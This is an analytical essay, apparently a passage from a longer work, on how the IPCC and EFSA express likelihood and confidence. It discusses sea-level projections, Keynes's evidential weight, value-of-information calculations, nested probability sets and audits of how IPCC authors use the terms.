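Much of the Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and scientists have proposed two ways it could break up faster than current models project. In marine ice sheet instability, the edge of the ice retreats into deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster, which causes further retreat. In marine ice cliff instability, the floating shelves at the edge disintegrate and leave ice cliffs so tall that they collapse under their own weight.

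Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues (2021) call these processes "poorly understood" and "characterized by deep uncertainty" in *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change*, a chapter of the Sixth Assessment Report. They included a process in their likely ranges for the ice sheets only if they had at least medium confidence that current models represent it, so they left out the two instabilities.

The summary for governments therefore treats sea level in two parts. For a scenario with very high emissions, Allan and colleagues give these figures for the rise in global mean sea level since 1995–2014:

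| | By 2100 | By 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely range (medium confidence) | 0.63–1.01 m | 0.98–1.88 m |
| Possible rise above that range (low confidence) | approaching 2 m | approaching 5 m |

Allan and colleagues write that the higher figures "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes". On the accompanying chart, a dashed curve shows the 83rd percentile of projections that include these processes. According to the caption, the curve is not part of a likely range because confidence in the projections is low. They did not give very likely ranges for sea level because the distribution of the poorly understood processes was too hard to estimate.

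The IPCC's previous approach was closer to EFSA's. According to RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, the IPCC had taken the range that models gave as "very likely" and called it "likely". The lower probability allowed for whatever the models left out. But readers who saw one range with one probability couldn't tell how much of the remaining doubt came from the models and how much from the missing processes. The new treatment shows them where the poorly understood part begins. It also gives governments a figure of nearly 5 metres, although no defined likelihood term applies to it.

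The drawback is that nobody planning a flood barrier to last until 2150 can find out how probable the higher figures are. An outcome that "cannot be ruled out" could have a probability of 0.1% or 15%. Allan and colleagues describe these outcomes as "low-likelihood, high-impact", but "low-likelihood" is not one of the IPCC's defined terms, and it suggests a judgement about probability that they decline to make anywhere else.

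The two formats are closer here than their rules imply. The likely range leaves out the instabilities, so it resembles an EFSA probability that holds only on a stated assumption, with an unquantified uncertainty described beside it. But EFSA's rules would have required experts who called an outcome low-likelihood to give at least a rough probability for it.

### Choosing between equally probable benefits

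Suppose a city can afford either a higher river wall or a gate against storm surges. Engineers give each an 80% probability of preventing a major flood over the next thirty years, and each would protect the same number of homes at the same cost. The wall's figure comes from a century of river records, and the gate's comes from one new computer model. Helgeson and colleagues think it seems reasonable in cases like this to give priority to the policy with more evidence and agreement behind it. The city could not do this if it had a report that gave only likelihoods.

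Keynes asked whether people ought to choose this way and found the question "highly perplexing". He knew of two older maxims, to use all the information you have and to get all you can, but neither helps if information about one option is bound to be scarce. He concluded that, other things being equal, the better course is the one that involves less risk and has results we know more about. He could not say how large the preference should be. As an illustration he wrote down a formula in which a benefit of size *A* with probability *p* is worth *cA*, where

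*c* = 2*pw* / ((2 − *p*)(1 + *w*))

and *w* is the weight, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 reduces the value of the benefit by a third, whatever its probability. Keynes called the coefficient "conventional" and doubted that the answer lay in a formula of this kind.

Keynes had also admitted that he couldn't think of a clear example in which weight should affect a decision, but he kept the idea. As *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts, he wrote in his *General Theory* that it would be foolish to rely heavily on "very uncertain" matters when forming expectations. He explained in a footnote that this did not mean "very improbable", and referred readers to his old chapter on weight.

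In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg published an example of people who do take weight into account. It uses nearly the same urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. Someone who can win €100 by drawing a red ball usually chooses the urn with the known mixture, and usually chooses it again if the prize is for a black ball instead. No probability for the unknown urn can explain both choices. The first implies that the person thinks red has a probability below 50% in that urn, and the second implies the same of black, but the two must add up to 100%. Ellsberg reported that some people kept to their choices even after thinking about the conflict, and later experimenters have found the same pattern many times.

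Many people choose this way, but that does not show that they should. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, replied to Ellsberg that anyone can remove the unknown urn's disadvantage by tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on. The chance of winning is then exactly 50% whatever the urn contains. But this works only when the bettor can choose the colour. The city can't toss a coin to decide whether it benefits from the gate holding or from it failing, so Raiffa's reply doesn't apply to the case of the wall and the gate.

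Another difficulty is that, according to Keynes himself, we often can't compare the weight of evidence about different conclusions. He thought we always can when two bodies of evidence are about the same conclusion and one includes everything in the other. Comparing a century of records with one model is easy, but a confidence scale that covers every subject in climate science must also rank evidence of very different kinds.

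### The reply from expected-utility theory

Keynes's question has a clear answer under expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, because evidential weight does not enter the calculation. One multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

Before the contaminated batch arrives, the importer can heat-treat the next batch for €15,000, or sell it untreated and lose €100,000 if it contains salmonella. Both experts put the probability of salmonella at 10%, so his expected loss from selling it untreated is €10,000 and he should not pay for treatment. The newcomer thinks the farm's contamination rate may well be above 15%, which would make treatment worth the money, but she also thinks it may be close to zero. For a single batch, only the average of the possible rates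 matters, and that is 10% for both experts.

If the importer will buy only this batch and can learn nothing more before he decides, the veteran's experience makes no difference to the decision. Likewise, the city has no reason to prefer the wall to the gate if it must choose once, now, and the 80% figures already allow for everything the engineers know. But if the engineers took the gate's 80% straight from the new model without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong, the city has a good reason to prefer the wall, because the gate's real probability should be lower.

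Weight starts to matter when the importer can gather more evidence before deciding. Suppose he trusts the newcomer and could first test an older batch from the same farm. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the test finds salmonella. If it does, her probability for the new batch rises to about 18.2%, and the expected loss from selling it untreated rises to about €18,200. He would then pay €15,000 for treatment, saving about €3,200 on average. A clean result would not change his decision, so the test is worth 10% of €3,200, or about €320. If he trusts the veteran instead, the test is worth nothing, because even a bad result would raise the probability only to 10.1%, and he would still sell the batch untreated.

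This value-of-information calculation supplies a rule that Keynes lacked. He agreed that people should often gather more evidence before acting, but saw "no evident principle" for deciding when to stop. Under expected-utility theory, the importer should stop when the next test would cost more than he expects it to save. That point depends heavily on the stakes. If he had to make one decision for a hundred new batches, the same test would be worth about €32,000 given the newcomer's beliefs, but still nothing given the veteran's.

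With a hundred batches, weight can matter even without a test. Both experts expect ten contaminated batches on average, but the newcomer puts the chance of more than twenty at 13%, while the veteran puts it well under 1%. If more than twenty would bankrupt the importer, he needs to know which expert gave him the 10% estimate.

These calculations don't require a confidence scale, because the two Beta curves contain all the information they use, and no one could calculate the €320 from "medium confidence". A critic of the IPCC can therefore argue that experts should publish the full distribution and drop the separate rating. Jebeile and Drouet (2014) raise the same issue from a philosophical perspective in *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC*. They say the IPCC's two metrics express "distinct and conflicting methodologies", ask whether formal theories of rational belief justify having both,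 and aim to show how to avoid doing so.

### When readers get only one number or range

The reply assumes that the importer has seen the curves. If he reads only "10%" in a report, he can't tell whether the test is worth €320 or nothing. At these costs, the test has value only if the expert's evidence is equivalent to fewer than 17 batches, which he can't determine from the report.

He also doesn't know how far to update the figure. If a contaminated batch arrives a month after the report, he can't tell whether to move to 18% or stay near 10%. This matters more for reports that people use for years, such as the IPCC's. The same problem arises when he combines two reports. If one gives 10% and the other 30%, based on different batches, he might average them to 20%. But if the 10% comes from one contaminated batch in ten and the 30% from 300 in 1,000, the combined evidence is 301 in 1,010,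 or about 30%.

Giving a range instead of a single probability does not reliably show how much evidence an expert has. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, defends a measure first suggested by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, in which a less precise probability indicates less evidence. This would work for published ranges only if experts widened them solely for lack of evidence, but EFSA's experts may also widen a range to save time or to cover a disagreement. An expert with little evidence may also have a precise probability. The newcomer's probability for the next batch is exactly 10%, and she could report it that way under EFSA's rules. If she wrote "0.6–28%" instead, she would be describing the farm's possible contamination rates, and EFSA does not allow its scale to be used for rates.

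Many important questions also concern events that can happen only once, so there is no long-run rate to draw a curve over. An expert can still show how firmly she holds her probability by stating what would change it, though neither format asks her to. She might put the probability that an ice shelf collapses by 2050 at 10%, but say she would raise it to 40% if a planned survey found warm water beneath the shelf and lower it to 6% if it didn't. Those figures imply that she thinks the survey has about a 12% chance of finding warm water, and a government could use them to judge roughly what it could learn from the survey.

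Sometimes an expert can't provide a full distribution either. Suppose she has no good reason to choose between the newcomer's curve, the veteran's, or any curve in between with the same average. The value of testing the older batch is then anywhere from nothing to €320. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) recommends reporting how the value varies across all distributions compatible with the evidence, and what it is under a stated decision rule. This is much more informative than "low confidence", but it requires experts to say which distributions the evidence allows. The ice-sheet authors found the distribution too difficult to estimate, and governments could at least tell from "low confidence" that the 2-metre and 5-metre figures had far less support than the likely range.

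## Proposals for combining probability and confidence

When IPCC authors write "very unlikely (medium confidence)", it is unclear whether "medium confidence" describes the state of knowledge about the outcome or the probability they have just given. Helgeson and colleagues showed that the IPCC's findings about climate sensitivity conflict under the first reading, and they proposed a version of the two-scale format that uses the second.

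### The conflict over climate sensitivity

The Fifth Assessment Report made these statements about climate sensitivity:

| Climate sensitivity | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1.5 and 4.5 °C | Likely (66–100%) | High |
| Below 1 °C | Extremely unlikely (0–5%) | High |
| Above 6 °C | Very unlikely (0–10%) | Medium |

Most readers would conclude that scientists know a lot about low and moderate values and less about very high ones. It also seems harmless to assume that mathematically equivalent statements deserve the same confidence, and that whatever follows from a statement deserves the same confidence as the statement itself.

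In the last row, the probability of a climate sensitivity above 6 °C is 0–10%. This is equivalent to saying, with medium confidence, that climate sensitivity is very likely (90–100%) to be 6 °C or less. But that range includes all the low and middle values for which confidence was supposed to be high.

The first row causes a problem in the other direction. A probability of at least 66% for 1.5–4.5 °C leaves at most about a third for all other values, including those above 6 °C. The first row therefore implies, with high confidence, that a value above 6 °C is "unlikely" (0–33%), yet the evidence about such values was supposed to justify only medium confidence.

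The 2021 findings conflict in the same way, since they combine high confidence in the likely range with only medium confidence in the upper limit of the very likely range.

The IPCC could avoid the conflict by using one confidence level for everything it says about a quantity, but then it couldn't tell readers that the evidence on the upper tail is weaker. Or it could say that confidence in a finding doesn't extend to what follows from it. A planner who calculated anything from an IPCC probability then wouldn't know how much confidence to have in the result. Helgeson and colleagues reject both options. They attribute the problem to the order of steps in the 2010 note, which has authors choose a confidence level before they consider likelihood, so that each outcome gets exactly one level.

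### Confidence in a probability range

Helgeson and colleagues suggest that authors judge the evidence and agreement for a specific probability statement, such as "the probability of a value above 6 °C is 0–10%". Authors can then have medium confidence in that statement and high confidence in a wider range for the same event, such as 0–33%. Readers then know that the evidence is good for a probability of at most 10% and very strong for one of at most 33%.

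Authors can have more confidence in a wider range because more studies support it, including studies too crude to support a narrow one, and because different lines of evidence agree on it more easily. They can therefore raise their confidence without new research by making a less precise claim. An audit by Katharine Mach and colleagues (2017) found that some Fifth Assessment Report authors already did this. The 2010 note contains no advice on how far to go, although the 2005 note included an instruction not to trivialise a statement just to increase confidence in it.

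The proposal uses a collection of probability distributions, which are curves showing how probable each value of climate sensitivity is. *Climate Change Assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) illustrates it with an invented example. The medium-confidence set contains the two curves that seem most plausible to the experts. One gives values above 6 °C a probability of almost zero, and the other gives them just under 10%. The high-confidence set adds some less plausible curves, which give those values a probability of up to 20%. At each confidence level, the experts report the lowest and highest probability that any curve in the set gives, so they would report 0–10% with medium confidence and 0–20% with high confidence. For values below 1 °C, they would report 0–1% with medium confidence and 0–5% with high confidence.

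Since each set lies inside the next, the range stays the same or widens as confidence rises. Several findings are consistent with each other if one nested family of sets could produce them all. The three findings in the table meet this condition. Findings of "0–10% with high confidence" and "20–33% with medium confidence" for the same event would not, because every curve in the medium-confidence set also belongs to the high-confidence set and so can't give more than 10%.

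The 20% comes from the invented curves. Many other families of curves fit what the IPCC published, so a reader with only the published findings can conclude no more than "at most about a third, with high confidence". To learn more, the reader would need the authors to report a second range. Bradley and colleagues looked for an IPCC finding that gave two confidence levels for the same outcome and found none. They recommend that authors start reporting a second range where the evidence allows it and the range would be informative.

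### Letting the stakes choose the range

Officials with two probability ranges for one event still have to choose which to use. Brian Hill, a decision theorist and co-author of both papers, proposed in 2013 that the choice should depend on the stakes. For a minor decision, people can rely on a range in which they have modest confidence. For a major one, they should use a range in which they have high confidence, even though it is wider.

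Suppose scientists report that the probability of an extreme storm surge in a bay over the next ten years is 0–10% with medium confidence and 0–33% with high confidence. A shopkeeper on the waterfront can pay €1,000 for a barrier that would prevent €5,000 of damage. The port authority can pay €100 million for a sea gate that would prevent €500 million of damage. Both are cautious, so they compare the cost of protection with the highest expected loss within the probability range they use.

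| | Cost of protection | Highest expected loss at 0–10% | Highest expected loss at 0–33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | €1,000 | €500 | €1,650 |
| Port authority | €100 million | €50 million | €165 million |

The shopkeeper and the port authority have the same ratio of cost to damage, and protection pays for itself if the probability is above 20%. The shopkeeper has little at stake, so medium confidence is enough for her, and she doesn't buy the barrier. The port authority wants high confidence, and it builds the gate. If they had received only the 0–10% range, neither would have bought protection.

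Comparing worst cases in this way is called maximin expected utility. Bradley and colleagues point out that multiplying all the gains and losses by the same number doesn't change the answer under maximin alone or under ordinary expected-utility theory. Their example compares riding a bus without a ticket with building a nuclear plant near a town. If the plant's benefits and the harm from an accident are 100,000 times larger, each of these rules gives the same answer in both cases. Hill's rule can give different answers, because it uses a wider set of curves when the stakes are larger.

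The rule also suits the IPCC's scale, which ranks confidence levels but doesn't measure the distances between them. Several competing rules need a numerical weight for each probability distribution, and no one can derive those weights from "medium" and "high". One of those rules uses the weights to average the expected results. This amounts to merging all the distributions into one, which removes the extra caution.

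### What the rule takes for granted

To apply Hill's rule, someone must decide how much confidence a given stake calls for. Hill represents this with a "cautiousness coefficient", which an individual can set according to her own attitudes. A government deciding on climate policy would have to set it for people in many countries, including some not yet born. Bradley and colleagues consider the choice of coefficient a question of values that scientists should leave to others, and they see it as an advantage that the rule separates this choice from the evidence.

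The decision also depends on how people use the range, which Hill's rule does not specify either. Critics of maximin think it too cautious because it ignores everything except the worst case. If the port authority gave equal weight to the best and worst cases in the 0–33% range, it would put the expected loss at half of €165 million, or €82.5 million, and would not build the gate. Building would make sense only if the authority gave the worst case a weight of more than about 61%.

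Different teams of experts must also mean the same thing by "high confidence". Probability has a natural scale from 0 to 1, but Bradley and colleagues admit that confidence has no comparable scale and that developing one would be a major challenge. They also expect some people to find one consequence of the nested sets implausible. If one team has high confidence that low rainfall is likely, and another has high confidence that low temperatures are likely, the model requires high confidence in the two statements taken together, although many people would be less sure of the pair than of either one. Low rainfall *combined with* low temperatures need not be likely. If each has a probability of 66%, the probability of both could be as low as 32%.

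Supporters of expected-utility theory reject the whole approach. Bradley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Broome, who tells climate policymakers to use expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". On his view, the port authority should ask for the scientists' best single probability and build the gate if it is above 20%. If a loss of €500 million would do more than 100,000 times as much harm as the shopkeeper's €5,000, for instance by bankrupting the port, the authority should include the extra harm in the value it assigns to the loss and leave the probabilities unchanged. This reply is persuasive when the experts have a best probability they would defend. When the figure is little more than a guess, the port's decision to spend €100 million may depend on whether someone happened to say 18% or 22%.

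### What the probabilities describe

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* criticises the proposal and asks what the curves in the nested sets represent. They could be candidates for an objective probability, like the bias of a coin. Confidence would then measure how sure the experts are that the true curve is in the set. The paper accepts that this interpretation makes sense but denies that it fits climate science, where the spread of the curves comes mostly from incomplete knowledge. The interpretation would also turn confidence into a probability, which the 2010 note forbids.

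The curves could instead represent degrees of belief that the evidence permits. The critic finds this interpretation more plausible but unworkable. Experts would need a collection of curves that each accounted for all the evidence, and for most climate variables nobody has produced even one. Climate sensitivity is an exception, largely because of a 2020 synthesis by Steven Sherwood and colleagues, but even that synthesis relied mainly on a single set of starting assumptions. Experts would then have to rank the curves by plausibility, and the critic knows of no principled way to do that.

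Experts also can't simply collect the curves from published studies. Most studies use only part of the evidence, such as temperature records or traces of ancient climates, so their curves aren't anyone's considered view of the answer. Experts should combine the partial results, and the combined curve may well be narrower than any of them. If two independent lines of evidence each make a sensitivity below 2 °C improbable, together they make it even less probable. Putting both curves into one set and reporting the highest and lowest probabilities would not show this.

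The critic also objects to a comparison with Keynes. Helgeson and colleagues say that confidence expresses something like his evidential weight, but in Keynes's account weight increases only when new evidence arrives. In the nested sets, experts gain confidence by widening the range while the evidence stays the same. The objection is sound, but it counts against the comparison more than against the proposal. Someone who glances at a jar of beans can reasonably be surer that it holds between 50 and 500 than that it holds between 190 and 210, because the same evidence supports the vaguer claim better. Many readers would expect "high confidence" to indicate how much research exists, but beside a wide range it may indicate very little about that.

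Existing IPCC likelihoods would be hard to use in either version. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier 2023) traces two findings to the statistics behind them. The estimate that greenhouse gases "likely" caused 0.5–1.3 °C of warming between 1951 and 2010 came from confidence intervals in two studies. A 90% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value 90% of the time over many repetitions, which is different from a 90% probability that the value lies in this particular interval. The climate-sensitivity range came from Bayesian studies, which start with a probability for each value and revise it in the light of data, but the starting probabilities were generally those of the studies' researchers, not the IPCC authors. Dethier concludes that readers can't take "likely" to express what the IPCC authors believe. EFSA's probabilities don't have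 this problem, because EFSA defines them as the judgements of its own experts.

In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) answered a comment that recommended against their proposal. They defended trading precision for confidence and blamed the opposition to it on "an overzealous Bayesianism" that doesn't suit the IPCC. They also denied having committed to one procedure for arriving at confidence levels, and said that IPCC authors had used a version of the disputed procedure in the Sixth Assessment Report.

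### The tiers in the sea-level projections

The sea-level projections in that report look like such a case. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) describes how they were built from four probability distributions for the rise by 2100. Two used results from ice-sheet modelling projects, one allowed for collapsing ice cliffs, and one relied on a formal survey of expert judgement. The report presents them in two "probability boxes" instead of averaging them. Each box contains every distribution in a chosen group, and one is labelled "medium confidence" and the other "low confidence".

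It is possible to get a range from a box without choosing among the distributions in it. Each distribution puts 66% of its probability between its own 17th and 83rd percentiles. A range from the lowest 17th percentile in the box to the highest 83rd therefore has a probability of at least 66% under every distribution. The likely range for sea level comes from the medium-confidence box in this way.

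Kopp and colleagues say that the sea-level team arrived at the idea of tiers independently, and the team's labels seem to run the opposite way from those of Helgeson and colleagues. Under the proposal, a wider range has higher confidence, but in the sea-level projections the box that extends to much higher seas has *low* confidence, apparently because the label describes how much the team trusted the ice-sheet projections it added to that box. A port authority following Hill's rule would look for the high-confidence range to plan its most expensive defences. In the IPCC's sea-level figures, the projections it would need are marked "low confidence", and an engineer who ignored them for that reason would build too low.

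### Keeping the two ratings apart

Mach, who helped to write the 2010 note, and her colleagues responded to the confusion differently. As Helgeson and colleagues describe it, their 2017 proposal would make a likelihood on its own the preferred way to report a finding. Where IPCC authors could give a likelihood, their conclusion would look much like one of EFSA's. Helgeson and colleagues object that readers would lose sight of the evidence behind the figure, though they accept that authors might move the confidence level into the chapter text if a simpler summary was worth the loss. That loss could matter in the storm-surge case, where the scientists would have to print either "very unlikely" or "unlikely", and their choice would determine whether the port authority built the gate.

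The risk scientist Terje Aven prefers to report both a probability and a rating of the strength of the knowledge behind it. In his view, every subjective probability depends on background knowledge, which includes the expert's assumptions. In 2009, he and Roger Flage proposed that experts call their knowledge weak if at least one of four conditions holds: their assumptions greatly simplify the problem, reliable data are lacking, experts disagree, or nobody understands the processes well enough to model them. Experts can call their knowledge strong only if the opposite of all four is true.

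These criteria are more definite than the IPCC's grid, but they can be harsh. In the oat drinks example, nobody had measured the toxin since producers changed their enzyme treatment. On a literal reading, that gap alone makes the knowledge weak, despite three decent surveys and broad agreement among specialists. An official also can't tell from the rating how far the probability might move. "66–90%, weak knowledge" could apply whether the probability might fall to 60% or to 10%, whereas a second range would show the difference.

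*Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, is a directive to American intelligence agencies from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It requires analysts to indicate how likely an event is and how much confidence they have in the basis for that judgement, but they must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC's "likely (medium confidence)" would break this rule, which later amendments left in place.

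The stated purpose is "to avoid confusion", and the National Intelligence University reports that senior readers' questions had revealed confusion when likelihood and confidence appeared in the same sentence. It also found that guidance differed on how analysts should choose a confidence level. All of the guidance put the quality of the sources first, but only some also told analysts to consider the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was deceiving them.

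The likelihood scale has seven steps that meet without overlapping, as EFSA's do, but the boundaries are different. "Likely" means 55–80%, and "very unlikely" means 5–20%, against 5–10% at EFSA and 0–10% at the IPCC. The scale stops at 1% and 99%. An analyst reporting on the oat drinks might write:

> Mean intake probably exceeded 2 micrograms per kilogram per day in 2025. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. Three surveys support it, but nobody has measured the toxin since producers changed their enzyme treatment.

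Giving the confidence level its own sentence leaves room for the reasons behind it and makes a reader less likely to mistake it for a second probability. ODNI also tells analysts to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would change their level of uncertainty. Here they could add that low readings in current products would make them doubt the conclusion. However, separating the two ratings wouldn't resolve the conflict over climate sensitivity, because the three findings would still imply the same things about one another.

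### EFSA's range as a single layer

Like one of the nested sets, an EFSA range of 66–90% gives the lowest and highest probabilities the experts will consider. But EFSA doesn't say how sure the experts must be that their probability belongs in the range, so an official can't tell whether the range corresponds to the medium-confidence set or the high-confidence one.

The cheese expert widened her range for the plastic film from 90–95% to 66–95% because the measuring method might be faulty. With a second layer, she could instead report both ranges, the narrower with medium confidence and the wider with high confidence. An official who needs to be at least 90% sure might accept the narrower range if restricting the film is cheap and easy to reverse, but could wait for a better test if the restriction would close a factory.

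The second range is most useful when the expert also gives the reason for it. An official who reads "66–95% if we allow for a fault in the measuring method" knows to check that method, and wouldn't know this from "high confidence" alone. EFSA's experts could write this under their current rules, without adopting a confidence scale.

The oat drinks are a harder case because the 66–90% probability depended on an assumption about the enzyme treatment. If the assessors could give a rough probability for that assumption, they could print the resulting wider range as a second layer. If they could say nothing about the treatment, the second layer would be 0–100%. This would show the official that the whole conclusion depends on the assumption, and it would appear next to the probability instead of in a note that people might leave out when they quote it.

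Choosing a single range also requires a judgement that EFSA would normally leave to officials. Bradley and colleagues note that IPCC authors who report a single confidence level are, in effect, suggesting how cautious their readers should be. An EFSA panel does the same when it decides how many doubts to include in its range. If a panel publishes 0–10% as the probability of a storm surge, it decides for the port how cautious to be, unless it adds that a more cautious reading of the same evidence would extend the range to 33%.

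## How report authors have used the two formats

Readers can compare findings from different chapters only if chapter authors use the terms in the same way. In the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report (2007), they often didn't, although they all had the same written guidance. The evidence about the IPCC is fairly good because several researchers have counted the terms in its reports. There is much less evidence about EFSA.

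### The 2010 review of the IPCC

The leaders of the three Working Groups met in July 2010 to discuss the problem. In its report on the meeting, the IPCC (2010) accepted that the distinction between its scales had not been completely clear and that inconsistent use had confused readers. The InterAcademy Council published its review the following month. The United Nations and the IPCC had requested it after errors were found in the 2007 report, including a much-publicised one about how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting. The review committee relied on examples and did not count how often authors had broken the rules.

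The Council's harshest examples came from the Working Group on impacts. In 2007 the IPCC still defined confidence as a probability, and "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The group's summary for governments contained 71 conclusions about future impacts, many without a date or climate scenario. One conclusion, rated "very high confidence", was that some future impacts of climate change would harm nearly all European regions, and it is hard to imagine what could disprove that. The Council warned that letting authors rate such statements would tend to make them write vaguely, and that "very high confidence" would then mean very little.

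The group also gave high confidence to claims with little evidence. For example, it wrote that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020. According to the Council, this claim rested on a small number of unpublished studies, and a rating of evidence and agreement would have shown how weak the support was. The Council added in a footnote that "up to" arguably made the claim certain to be true, since a fall of 2% would also satisfy it.

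The ratings in question were probabilities, though people sometimes blame the confidence scale for these failures. An EFSA panel that put 80% on the same sentences would have done no better. EFSA's demand for a well-defined question would have helped, and the IPCC's authors could have met it while keeping both of their scales.

The Council had a different complaint about the physical science group, which sometimes used confidence instead of likelihood in a way that could look arbitrary. The group had "high confidence" that sea-level rise had sped up between the 19th and 20th centuries, but wrote that melting ice sheets had "very likely" contributed to the rise since 1993. The Council could not see what the second scale added. One can have very high confidence that a double six is extremely unlikely with two fair dice (the probability is 1 in 36, or about 3%), but it is simpler to say that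 it is extremely unlikely. The example makes the Council's case look stronger than it is, because everyone knows how fair dice behave. A second rating would be of some use to a reader if nobody had examined the dice.

The group on cutting emissions rated only evidence and agreement. The Council approved of this because 22 of the 26 main conclusions in the group's summary were qualitative. It recommended that all three groups give such ratings in their summaries. It also complained that readers could not tell whose judgements the ratings expressed or how the authors had reached them.

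### Confidence and likelihood in the Fifth Assessment Report

The 2010 note was supposed to fix this. In 2017, Mach and her colleagues compared the uncertainty terms in the summaries of the Fourth and Fifth Assessment Reports, including the summaries at the front of each chapter. The Fifth Report used more terms overall and relied more on confidence, and statements of low certainty became rarer in the summaries for governments. According to a passage that Helgeson and colleagues quote, the teams also "adopted a spectrum of approaches" to the relationship between confidence and likelihood, and often did not make clear which one they had taken.

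Suppose a climate model gives a 95% probability that a region will become drier, and the authors have moderate doubts about the model. They could deal with the doubts in at least three ways:

| What the team does about its doubts | What it prints |
|---|---|
| Lowers the probability | Likely |
| Rates them separately | Very likely (medium confidence) |
| Drops the probability | Medium confidence |

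A reader who compared the three findings would think the teams disagreed about the region. The first finding also looks the same as one from a team that got 75% from a model it trusted. If a fourth team reported "likely (medium confidence)", the reader could not tell whether that team had already lowered the probability to account for the doubts that "medium" describes.

Vague outcomes also remained. Helgeson and colleagues cite a finding that monsoon onset dates are "*likely* to be early or not to change much". They think authors may assign a probability to an outcome this broad, but nobody could settle a bet on it without first agreeing what counts as "much". In the summary on impacts, many ratings again followed general statements. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a commentary on that summary, remarked that "high confidence" at the end of such a statement seems to add little more than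 "we think that". Dethier notes that Crimmins (2020) documented many of the same difficulties in the US government's climate reports.

Another count covered the physical science volume of the Fifth Assessment Report. *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (ConservationBytes, 2019), written by the researchers who did the count, says they had expected mostly extreme ratings because of the overwhelming consensus that humans are changing the climate. The average confidence rating was only medium and the average likelihood term was "likely", which they considered remarkably conservative. But these averages don't show that the ratings were too cautious. The consensus is about whether people are warming the planet, while the volume also rates many narrower claims, such as the one about monsoon dates, for which middling certainty may be right.

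### The special reports of 2018 and 2019

The IPCC published special reports on 1.5 °C of warming (2018), land (2019), and the oceans and frozen regions (2019) before the main volumes of its Sixth Assessment Report. Their authors worked under the same 2010 note. The summaries for governments contain far more ratings than before. Each of the 2019 summaries has about 11 terms per page, compared with an average of 4.3 in the Fourth Assessment Report.

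Nearly all of these terms are confidence levels, which make up about 79%, 94% and 98.5% of the terms in the three summaries. Those shares limit how often a confidence level could have appeared beside a likelihood. Even if every other term had been a likelihood with its own confidence level, about 74% of the confidence levels in the first summary would have had no likelihood beside them, and about 93% and 98% in the other two. The typical IPCC finding in these summaries therefore has a confidence level and no likelihood, so the pairing of the two, which causes most of the theoretical trouble, is the exception.

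The InterAcademy Council had wanted every IPCC summary to rate evidence and agreement. Those ratings are still common in the chapters, but the 2018 summary has none, and they make up 1.5% or less of the uncertainty terms in each of the 2019 summaries. A minister who reads only the summary can't tell whether "medium confidence" means that the evidence was thin or that the experts disagreed.

Low-confidence findings also drop out between the chapters and the summary. People who had worked on the two 2019 reports said in interviews that this happens because space is short and governments have to approve the text. One author imagined governments responding to a list of low-confidence findings with "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know." Authors could still include such a finding if governments cared about the subject, but they had to defend it. The many high ratings in a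 summary are therefore partly a result of selection, and are weak evidence of how much of climate science is well established.

The fourteen interviewees (twelve authors and two members of the IPCC Bureau, which oversees the assessments) disagreed about what the scales mean. Most treated the grid of evidence and agreement as a formula for finding the confidence level, although the 2010 note contains no formula. Two thought that a rating of evidence and agreement only describes the literature, while confidence also expresses a personal commitment to the finding. Most also thought that a likelihood is the result of a particular model or statistical study, and that authors must then judge that result by assigning confidence. But one saw "very confident" and "very likely" as expressing about the same degree of trust, which would make a second rating redundant.

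The difference affected what they wrote. One team working on the oceans report could have analysed its projections of glacier melt statistically, but because the glacier models were fairly simple, it reported medium confidence and gave no likelihood, as in the last row of the table above. An author on the team admitted that the team had not done this consistently and was unsure whether it should. A chapter of the land report says that large shifts in land use "will likely be necessary" to keep up with demand, where "likely" apparently has its everyday sense. A reader who knew the IPCC's scale would take it to mean a probability of at least 66%.

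Some of the inconsistency has practical causes. Most authors do IPCC work on top of their ordinary jobs, and the special reports had shorter deadlines than the main ones. Some teams wrote their sections first and added the ratings later, once they knew which findings would go into the chapter's summary. One author had been encouraged to end every section with a sentence containing a rating. Several authors asked for practice examples in their own subjects, and one wanted an outsider to check the terms before publication.

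Fourteen people are a small sample, and only two of them had previously worked on a physical science volume, where authors use likelihood most. The interviews are good evidence that trained authors read the rules differently, but they don't reliably show how common each reading is.

### EFSA's opinion on chickens

There seem to be no comparable counts of EFSA's probabilities, so the evidence comes from individual opinions. In *Welfare of broilers on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023), EFSA's experts advised the European Commission on chickens reared for meat. The Commission had asked, among other things, how much space the birds need.

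The experts put the highest acceptable density at 11 kg of live bird per square metre, or five birds of 2.2 kg each. They concluded that above this density, birds get worse sores on their feet, walk less well and lack the space for behaviour they need to perform. They gave this conclusion "66–100% certainty". They had questioned specialists about sores and walking, and had separately modelled how much room the birds' behaviour takes up.

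That range, 66–100%, matches the IPCC's "likely", whereas EFSA's own "likely" stops at 90%. The experts apparently each chose one of three ranges (over 50%, 66–100% or 90–100%), then discussed their choices and agreed on one. EFSA's rules allow ranges this wide, but all three run up to 100%, so they overlap, as the ranges on EFSA's scale did until EFSA removed the overlap in 2018.

Such a short list may be justified, because a panel with dozens of conclusions to rate can agree more quickly on one of three ranges than on one of nine. But officials learn less from it, because a range this wide can hide even a large disagreement within the panel.

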